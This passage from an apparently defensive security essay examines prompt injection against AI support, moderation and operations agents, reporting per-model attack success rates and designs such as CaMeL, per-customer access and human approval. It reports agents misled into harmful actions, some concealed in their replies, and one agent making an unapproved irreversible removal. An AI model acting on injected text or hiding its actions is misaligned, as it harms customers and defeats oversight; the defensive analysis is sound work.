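About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. The rates below cover 37 of the scenarios, because the organisers' results exclude the four from an opening round.

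| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | about 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | about 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 200 |

The other eight models fell between the two extremes, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the link was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability, so a company can't count on general progress in AI to protect it.

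The competitors had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause and which tools the model had been using. Someone who submits a ticket to Kettle & Crane sees none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the model, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

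The rates are too low in another respect, because real attackers don't always need to hide what happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. If the shop's agent sorts reviews overnight and nobody reads its final reply, 16% is the more relevant figure.

Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so an expert would probably need fewer attempts and a beginner more.

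### Are newer models harder to mislead?

The models in the competition date from 2025. If later models resist nearly all injections, the history of staff-tool attacks may be too pessimistic a guide.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models available by May 2026. Each powered the agent OpenClaw on a real server, with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

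Those rates include 15 attacks that worked on every model, in which an unverified person addressed the agent in a group chat. These attacks resemble the account takeovers at Meta more than they resemble an instruction hidden in a ticket. If each attack ran once, as the percentages suggest, the most resistant model failed in three of the other 154 cases and the least resistant failed in 35.

Developers report lower rates for more recent models.

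| Model | What the test measured | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of direct injection | 0.01% |

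The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The earlier Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% of the time in the Gray Swan test, so the rate fell by almost two thirds. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the next version of Fable. Anthropic released a further version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

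*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers results that OpenAI published on 7 October, in which 2.87% of indirect injection attempts succeeded. Two months earlier, the success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.77% for indirect and about 0.05% for direct injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If the tests are comparable, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter. The much lower direct rate matters little to a company that connects an agent to its staff tools, because attacks there come mostly through material the agent reads. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach at a real company.

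PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test, measures attacks on long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark in which anyone has successfully attacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model resists the attacks in most existing tests, but that different attacks can expose weaknesses those tests miss. Google's earlier models had also become more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

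A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, so some targets were evidently much easier to compromise than others.

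Models are clearly getting harder to mislead, so the older record exaggerates the danger from a casual attacker who tries once, though less so the danger from someone who can keep trying. Even the best recent results don't cover a particular company's tickets, tools and permissions.

### Few known victims

If the argument is right, one might expect more victims by now. Kirchner and colleagues found blind XSS on only 18 of 100,000 websites. Most attacks on AI agents have been demonstrations, including four by research teams that Constantin describes, which appeared within about ten days in July 2026. The unauthorised release of Cline is the clearest exception.

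The rarity of blind XSS is weak evidence about how many companies are exposed to attacks on agents. XSS requires a developer to make a mistake, and most websites in the study had none that the test could reach. Agents inherit their susceptibility to injection from the language model, and every model in the competition was susceptible to some degree. The share of exposed companies therefore depends on how many let an agent both read strangers' text and do something an attacker wants, and it could be far higher than 18 in 100,000.

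The lack of known thefts is harder to dismiss, though it may be partly because victims don't notice them. In the competition, participants got models to take thousands of harmful actions that left no sign in the models' replies. Users can often look at a record of what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

But concealment can't explain everything. Even if nobody notices the injection, people may notice what follows, such as fraudulent payments or a demand for ransom. If criminals had been stealing customers' data through agents on a large scale, investigators would probably have traced some of the thefts to an agent. Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. If that is right, some companies have already suffered serious harm. But an average doesn't show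 how many breaches there were, or whether text from customers caused any of them.

Criminals may also need time to adopt a new method. Sansec reported attacks on shops that used Mirasvit's software about three months after researchers published its flaw. Someone submitted a hostile issue to Cline 27 days after Khan's private report, before he had published anything. SQL injection took more than a decade to reach its peak. Some methods never seem to become common. Hostile terminal text was an old idea by 2003, but Moore still illustrated it with a fictitious case.

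Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so a few years with little crime could be the start of either pattern. The spread of agents makes the SQL pattern more likely, because a method becomes more useful to criminals as more companies expose something valuable to it. But criminals often have easier options. The intruder at Okta used a stolen password, and the hackers who targeted Meta simply asked the assistant to change an email address. As long as such methods work, attackers have less reason to learn how to mislead a well-trained model.

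The argument's conclusion is therefore sound if it means that some outsiders will reach privileged systems through agents. One outsider probably already has, at Cline. The evidence doesn't yet show that such attacks will become as common as SQL injection was.

### Four predictions

The older attacks also support more specific predictions, which are easier to check.

| Prediction | Basis in older attacks | Record for AI agents |
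|---|---|---|
| Incidental fields will matter | 19 of Kirchner and colleagues' 20 flaws involved request headers or web addresses | Partly borne out |
| Effects will be delayed | Blind XSS ran up to ten days after submission | Partly borne out |
| Shared vendors will spread one flaw widely | Mirasvit, Zendesk and Log4j each exposed many companies | Borne out |
| People will underrate the severity | Mirasvit's flaw scored 5.4 out of 10 | Partly borne out |

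This test is easy to pass, because anyone who writes such predictions now already knows many of the AI cases. The researchers also know the older attacks, and De Ceukelaire has worked on both kinds. People tend to find flaws where they are used to looking, whether or not criminals would choose the same places.

**Incidental fields.** Researchers have misled agents through log entries, false error reports and requests that a firewall had blocked. The known attempts outside the laboratory used more obvious places, such as the issue submitted to Cline and the web page of the scam advertisement. Incidental fields may matter less for agents than for staff tools. Developers may protect forms better than headers against XSS, which gives an attacker a reason to try the headers. No field is reliably protected against prompt injection, so an attacker can often just write a ticket. Logs are still attractive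 to an attacker because an agent may give their contents more weight than a customer's complaint.

The delay between planting malicious text and its taking effect should shrink as companies let agents start work without a person. In blind XSS, the delay came mostly from waiting for someone to open a page. In the Supabase and SalesBleed demonstrations, nothing happened until an employee asked the assistant about the right record. The Copilot Studio agent, which answered email by itself, sent out data within seconds. Agents that keep notes between tasks could lengthen the delay. One of the July attacks that Constantin describes involved poisoning an agent's memory, and text stored there might influence the agent long after it arrived.

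**Shared vendors.** Salesforce and Mirasvit both had flaws in products that many companies use. Companies that buy different AI agents may likewise be relying on the same language model. Weaknesses can also extend across models from competing developers. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Of the 44 replayed attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. However, an injected instruction is less reliable than code that exploits a flaw in a help desk. Some attacks in the competition failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before.

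Formal severity ratings have mostly gone against this prediction. Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw scored 9.4 out of 10, and Microsoft classed the Copilot Studio flaw as critical. Companies' handling of reports fits it better. Cline gave Khan no substantive reply for more than five weeks, and Cursor's makers answered a report about stolen keys by calling it a known issue. A high score has the same weakness as Mirasvit's low one, since it can't reflect what each company lets its agent do.

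## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Filters and better-trained models make it less likely that a hostile ticket misleads a company's agent. Narrow permissions, fixed rules and human approval limit the damage a misled agent can cause, and most of them would still work even if every hostile ticket misled the model.

### Two hundred tickets

Suppose each hostile ticket has a 0.5% chance of misleading Kettle & Crane's support agent, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. Each ticket then fails with probability 0.995. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 tickets succeeds is

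1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

Suppose the shop installs a filter that stops nine out of ten of the attacks that used to work. Each ticket's chance of success falls to 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds falls to about 9.5%. The filter helps, but an attacker can bring the chance back to 63% by sending 2,000 tickets.

The shop has 100,000 customers. If the agent can read all their records, one successful attack can expose all of them, so 200 tickets expose about 63,000 records on average. The filter reduces that to about 9,500. If the agent can read only the record of the customer who sent the ticket, each success exposes one record, probably the attacker's own. On average, one of the 200 tickets works, so the expected loss is one record.

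These figures assume independent attempts. In practice, a ticket that fails once will probably keep failing if the attacker resends it to the same model. An attacker who studies the replies and rewrites the ticket may do better each time, unless the shop notices and blocks them. Success rates can also vary widely between shops. If attacks work 10% of the time at one shop in twenty and never at the others, the average is still 0.5%, but 200 tickets would almost certainly succeed at those shops and fail everywhere else. The chance of success at a randomly chosen shop would then be about 5%, not 63%.

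The limit on harm doesn't depend on any of this. Even if all 200 tickets succeed, the restricted agent exposes at most 200 records.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after a company has enforced its controls. It advises companies to look for the most serious action an agent can complete without needing approval from a person or another system.

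### What filters and training can do

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, present one of the better recent results for filtering. Their system steps in only when an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It then measures how much each piece of text contributed to that choice:

influence of a text = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except that text)

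If a support worker asks for a summary of a ticket and the assistant proposes emailing the customer list, the ticket has influenced that action far more than the worker's request has. CausalArmor treats this as a sign of injection. Another model then removes the suspicious instructions from the ticket, the software hides the reasoning the assistant produced after reading them, and the assistant decides again. In tests on two benchmarks, almost no attacks succeeded, and the agents stayed nearly as useful and fast as they were without protection.

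CausalArmor needs a trusted request to compare with the ticket. An agent that settles tickets alone has only the shop's general instructions, and the ticket is the legitimate reason for almost every refund it gives. The method might therefore suit a support worker's assistant better than an agent that has replaced the worker.

A recent result on training is less encouraging. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that several defences built into models stopped nearly all attacks of one familiar kind but let through substantially more of other kinds. One likely reason is that recent models were trained on the common test attacks. Filters also do worse when attackers adapt to them, so a good score on a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence that a filter will stop a determined attacker.

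Official advice treats filters as one layer among several. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend them in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), but expect controls on an agent's input to reduce the risks only partially. Filters are still worth having because they stop most casual attempts and force a serious attacker to send more tickets, which gives staff more chances to notice.

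### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that an account should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A support agent that reads order histories and issues refunds arguably already falls outside those limits.

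For such an agent, the most valuable form of least privilege is per-customer access. When Nora logs in and opens a ticket, the shop's software obtains a temporary credential that works only for her records. The database rejects any request the model makes for other records. The model must not be able to choose which customer the credential covers, because it could then access any customer's records.

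Per-customer access depends on knowing who wrote the ticket. If an attacker convinces the shop that he is Nora, as the hackers convinced Meta that they were other Instagram users, the agent will show him Nora's record, but not the records of the other 99,999 customers.

Permissions also need to expire. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company's agent sorts support tickets and checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component the company added, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request separately would have made the stored permissions useless.

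Per-customer access makes some cases harder for the shop to handle. If Nora sends a teapot to her brother and he reports that the lid is cracked, his ticket doesn't let the agent see her order, so an employee has to resolve it. The agent also can't notice that five customers at one address have all reported missing parcels.

### Whose account does the agent use?

Many companies already have careful rules about what each employee may see, but an agent that logs in with its own account can bypass them.

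Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2026, describes a month of security testing on two agents in everyday use. One helped employees with IT and security, and the other helped developers. Both acted through service accounts that had more access than the employees making the requests.

Suppose a packer at Kettle & Crane isn't allowed to open the payroll system, but the shop's Slack agent is. When he asks the agent for a colleague's salary, the payroll system checks the agent's access instead of his and returns the figure. Its rules about packers are still in force, but it doesn't apply them to this request. Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records for the same reason.

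The shop can fix this by passing the packer's identity along with the request, so that the payroll system checks his permissions too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and have less where possible. Giving the agent less access is important for staff tools because a support worker may open any customer's account, so an agent with exactly her permissions can still reach all 100,000 records.

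Beede also found that in Slack conversations with several participants, an agent leaked employees' email and Zoom data to colleagues. Checking who asked doesn't solve this, because other people can read the answer. In another test, access to GitHub continued after somebody had disconnected it. OpenAI similarly warns that stopping an agent's task may not cancel a credential that another service has already received. To cut off an agent, a company has to stop the work, cancel the credentials, and check that both have taken effect.

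Two agents are too few to tell how common these faults are. But a service account is often the easiest way to connect an agent to several systems, so other companies have probably used one too.

### Separating reading from acting

Per-customer access doesn't suit every task, since some agents have to work with many people's data. Another approach is to separate the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

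| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead to the wrong choice from the list | Help with requests nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the wording of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads |
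| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Distort the answer about its own document | Details that don't fit the permitted answers |
| Dual model | One model acts but never sees outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the information that the reading model extracts | Tasks that the acting model can't plan without seeing the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Corrupt the data that the program uses | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
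| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion | Replies that respond to details of the message |

For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The chatbot might translate Nora's message into an order lookup, discard the message, and write its reply from the result. This would remove any instruction in her message before the model wrote the reply, but it would also remove her explanation that she needs the teapot by Friday.

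These arguments rest on how the systems are designed, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate them with ten case studies. Researchers have since tested a system that implements the dual-model idea.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a program that the acting model writes in advance. Suppose a support worker asks an assistant to update Nora's delivery address using her latest ticket.

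1. A privileged model sees only the worker's request. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts the address and updates the order.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the ticket where the privileged model can't see it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an address.
4. The software checks whether the shop's rules allow an address from that source, and then updates the order.

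An instruction hidden in the ticket could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. But the instruction couldn't add a step that emails customer records to a stranger, because the privileged model had finished writing the program before any model read the ticket.

The check in step 4 guards against the wrong address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the company writes rules about those labels. The rules have to be strict, because *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested attacks that falsify data without giving orders and found that only CaMeL's strictest setting stopped them all.

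*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. One of the researchers had helped design CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attack cases in each setup.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
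| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The newer models resisted nearly every attack without CaMeL, so it had little to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since its 0% attack success rate may reflect which attacks the benchmark included. For a company with a strong model, CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection against added steps comes from its design and would hold against a cleverer attack.

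The few attacks that still worked with CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. One agent kept a stranger's text apart from its own instructions but then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Something similar happened when a coding agent trusted the conclusions of Sentry's error-analysing agent. The researchers changed CaMeL so that agents send each other instructions and outside data separately, and no attack then succeeded.

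CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the messages between agents lowered it by about 3 further points on average, and by less than 1 point for those two models. The loss may keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs for data they haven't seen.

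Some tasks don't allow such a program. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used to test these defences, require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL was far less useful on these tasks, and two filters blocked almost all useful work because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. A shop should therefore consider how much of its agent's work it could plan in advance. Finding out why the contact form crashed, for example, is much harder to plan than updating an address.

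Supabase has recommended that companies running their own AI systems on private data strongly consider CaMeL. Neither Kettle & Crane nor a small help-desk vendor could easily build it, so they would probably benefit more from simpler designs such as a fixed list of actions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can use a short rule to spot the agents that need such treatment. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

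- it processes text from people the company doesn't trust
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or there should be some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns agents that can send private data out, and widened it to include agents that can make changes. The rule therefore covers an agent that reads customer messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds, even if it can't leak anything.

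The rule's main strength is that it is easy to apply, but it treats each property as either present or absent. An agent that can read one customer's record and an agent that can read 100,000 both have access to private data, even though the number of records mattered most in the calculation above. An agent can also satisfy the rule and still be a useful target for attackers. For example, a moderation agent that sees only public reviews may have no access to private data, but an attacker could still mislead it into publishing a hostile review. Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't replace least privilege.

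Less than six months later, Meta introduced a support assistant that seems to have had all three properties. The account takeovers suggest that the check on its actions wasn't reliable enough.

### Restricting links and messages

A company can make data theft harder by restricting where an agent can send data. Meta suggests letting an agent send email only to trusted recipients and open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones the agent composed itself. An address the agent composes can contain stolen data, as in ForcedLeak.

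Kettle & Crane could let its support agent write only to the verified address of the customer who opened the ticket, and include only links from a list the shop maintains. The agent then couldn't send Nora a link to a courier's new tracking page until somebody added it to the list. The shop could also set a content security policy on the ticket page, though that wouldn't cover email.

Such lists need maintenance, as the expired domain on Salesforce's list showed. They also can't block the reply to the customer. If an attacker opened the ticket, only limits on what the agent can read keep other people's data out of that reply.

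OpenAI makes a related point about an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies for approval. The approval step only controls whether a reply is sent. The agent has already read the data by then, and the data may leave by another permitted route. A company therefore has to restrict both what the agent reads and where it can send data.

### Human approval

The official guidance relies heavily on human judgment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve any high-impact action, such as deleting important records or resetting a system. They add that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a misled agent could treat a harmful action as routine.

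Approval works only if the person pays attention. Suppose the support agent proposes 300 refunds a day. At 30 seconds each, an employee spends two and a half hours approving them. If one in 3,000 results from an attack, she sees a bad one about every ten days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading confirmations they find annoying.

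The shop could require approval only for refunds above £50. If that leaves 20 refunds a day, the employee can spend five minutes on each and still finish in less time than before. Smaller refunds would need a different limit, such as a daily total that ordinary software enforces. With a total of £500, the shop could lose at most £500 a day through unchecked refunds.

She also needs the right information. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the record it would change and where anything would be sent. For a refund, she should see the amount, the order and the account receiving the money, all taken from the shop's own records. If she sees only the agent's summary, she is relying on a model that the ticket may have misled.

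The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This takes less human attention, but the extra agents may add less protection than expected, because many attacks that work on one model also work on others. A second agent would be a better check if it saw the proposed action and the shop's records but not the customer's text.

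### Records that allow reversal

Some harmful actions will get through, so the company needs a more detailed log than usual to undo them. If the agent changes Nora's address, the log should include the old address, the ticket that led to the change, and the credential the agent used. An employee can then restore the address and find every other change that came from the same ticket.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a task for its user. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Nobody had attacked the agent, but a company would need the same records to undo this kind of mistake as to repair the damage from an attack.

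The agent shouldn't be able to alter the logs needed to investigate an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The logs also create risks because they contain customers' data and may contain the text of the attack, which could mislead another agent that reads them during an investigation.

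The shop can restore a deleted review within minutes, but it can't reverse a leak of 100,000 addresses. Refunds fall between these two cases. The shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, which would give staff time to cancel the bad ones but make every honest customer wait.

### What the limits cost three agents

The same limit can be cheap for one agent and expensive for another.

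| Limit | Support agent can't | Moderation agent can't | Operations agent can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Settle a problem that involves two customers' orders | Compare a review with others like it | Trace a fault into systems it can't read |
| Separating reading from acting | Handle requests that nobody planned for | Explain its decision in its own words | Change its plan after reading a log |
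| Restricted links and messages | Send a link that isn't on the list | Open a link in a review to check it | Look up an unfamiliar error on the web |
| Human approval | Pay larger refunds at night | Ban a spammer immediately | Make major repairs while the engineers are asleep |
| Reversible actions | Pay refunds without a delay | Permanently delete a review | Make a repair before saving the current settings |

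Kettle & Crane should start by giving the support agent per-customer access, because this removes the largest possible loss and interferes with few tickets. The agent should be able to write only to the customer who opened the ticket. Ordinary software should check each refund against the shop's rules and the daily total, and a person should approve the larger ones. An attacker could still get a few small goodwill payments or a foolish reply to post online. Kettle & Crane can tolerate that, as it tolerates the mistakes of its human staff.

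The moderation agent only needs to read one review at a time and answer "publish", "reject" or "ask a person". It does not need the ability to ban accounts or run commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar design to a program that summarises product reviews, so that a hostile review affects only its own assessment. Similar limits would have prevented the theft at Cline, if an injection caused it, because the issue sorter could not have run the attacker's program.

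A hostile review can still mislead the agent into approving it, because the agent's whole job is to decide which reviews to approve. The shop can have an employee read a random sample of published reviews to find wrongly approved ones that nobody complains about. Ordinary software could catch groups of suspicious reviews by comparing when they arrived and which accounts posted them, so the agent wouldn't need to read them together.

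The **operations agent** is the hardest to restrict, because it needs wide access to find a fault and can't plan its investigation in advance. The shop could remove passwords and customers' data from the logs, let the agent read them freely, and limit its repairs to a short list. The list might include restarting a service or returning to the previous release, provided an engineer has confirmed that the release has no known security flaws. AIOpsShield could hide visitors' text from the agent, but this might also hide the cause of some faults.

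Other repairs would need approval, and ordinary software can check that the agent's plan includes it before the agent begins. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to examine every path through an agent's planned program. Under one of their example rules, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only if the security incident team approves. If a path lacks that step, CaMeLoT reports the path to the model, which can correct its plan before using any tools. This works only for the parts of the job that the agent can plan in advance.

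In its July 2026 advice on agents for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent. These measures do not prevent a wrong diagnosis, so an engineer should check the logs herself before accepting the agent's explanation.
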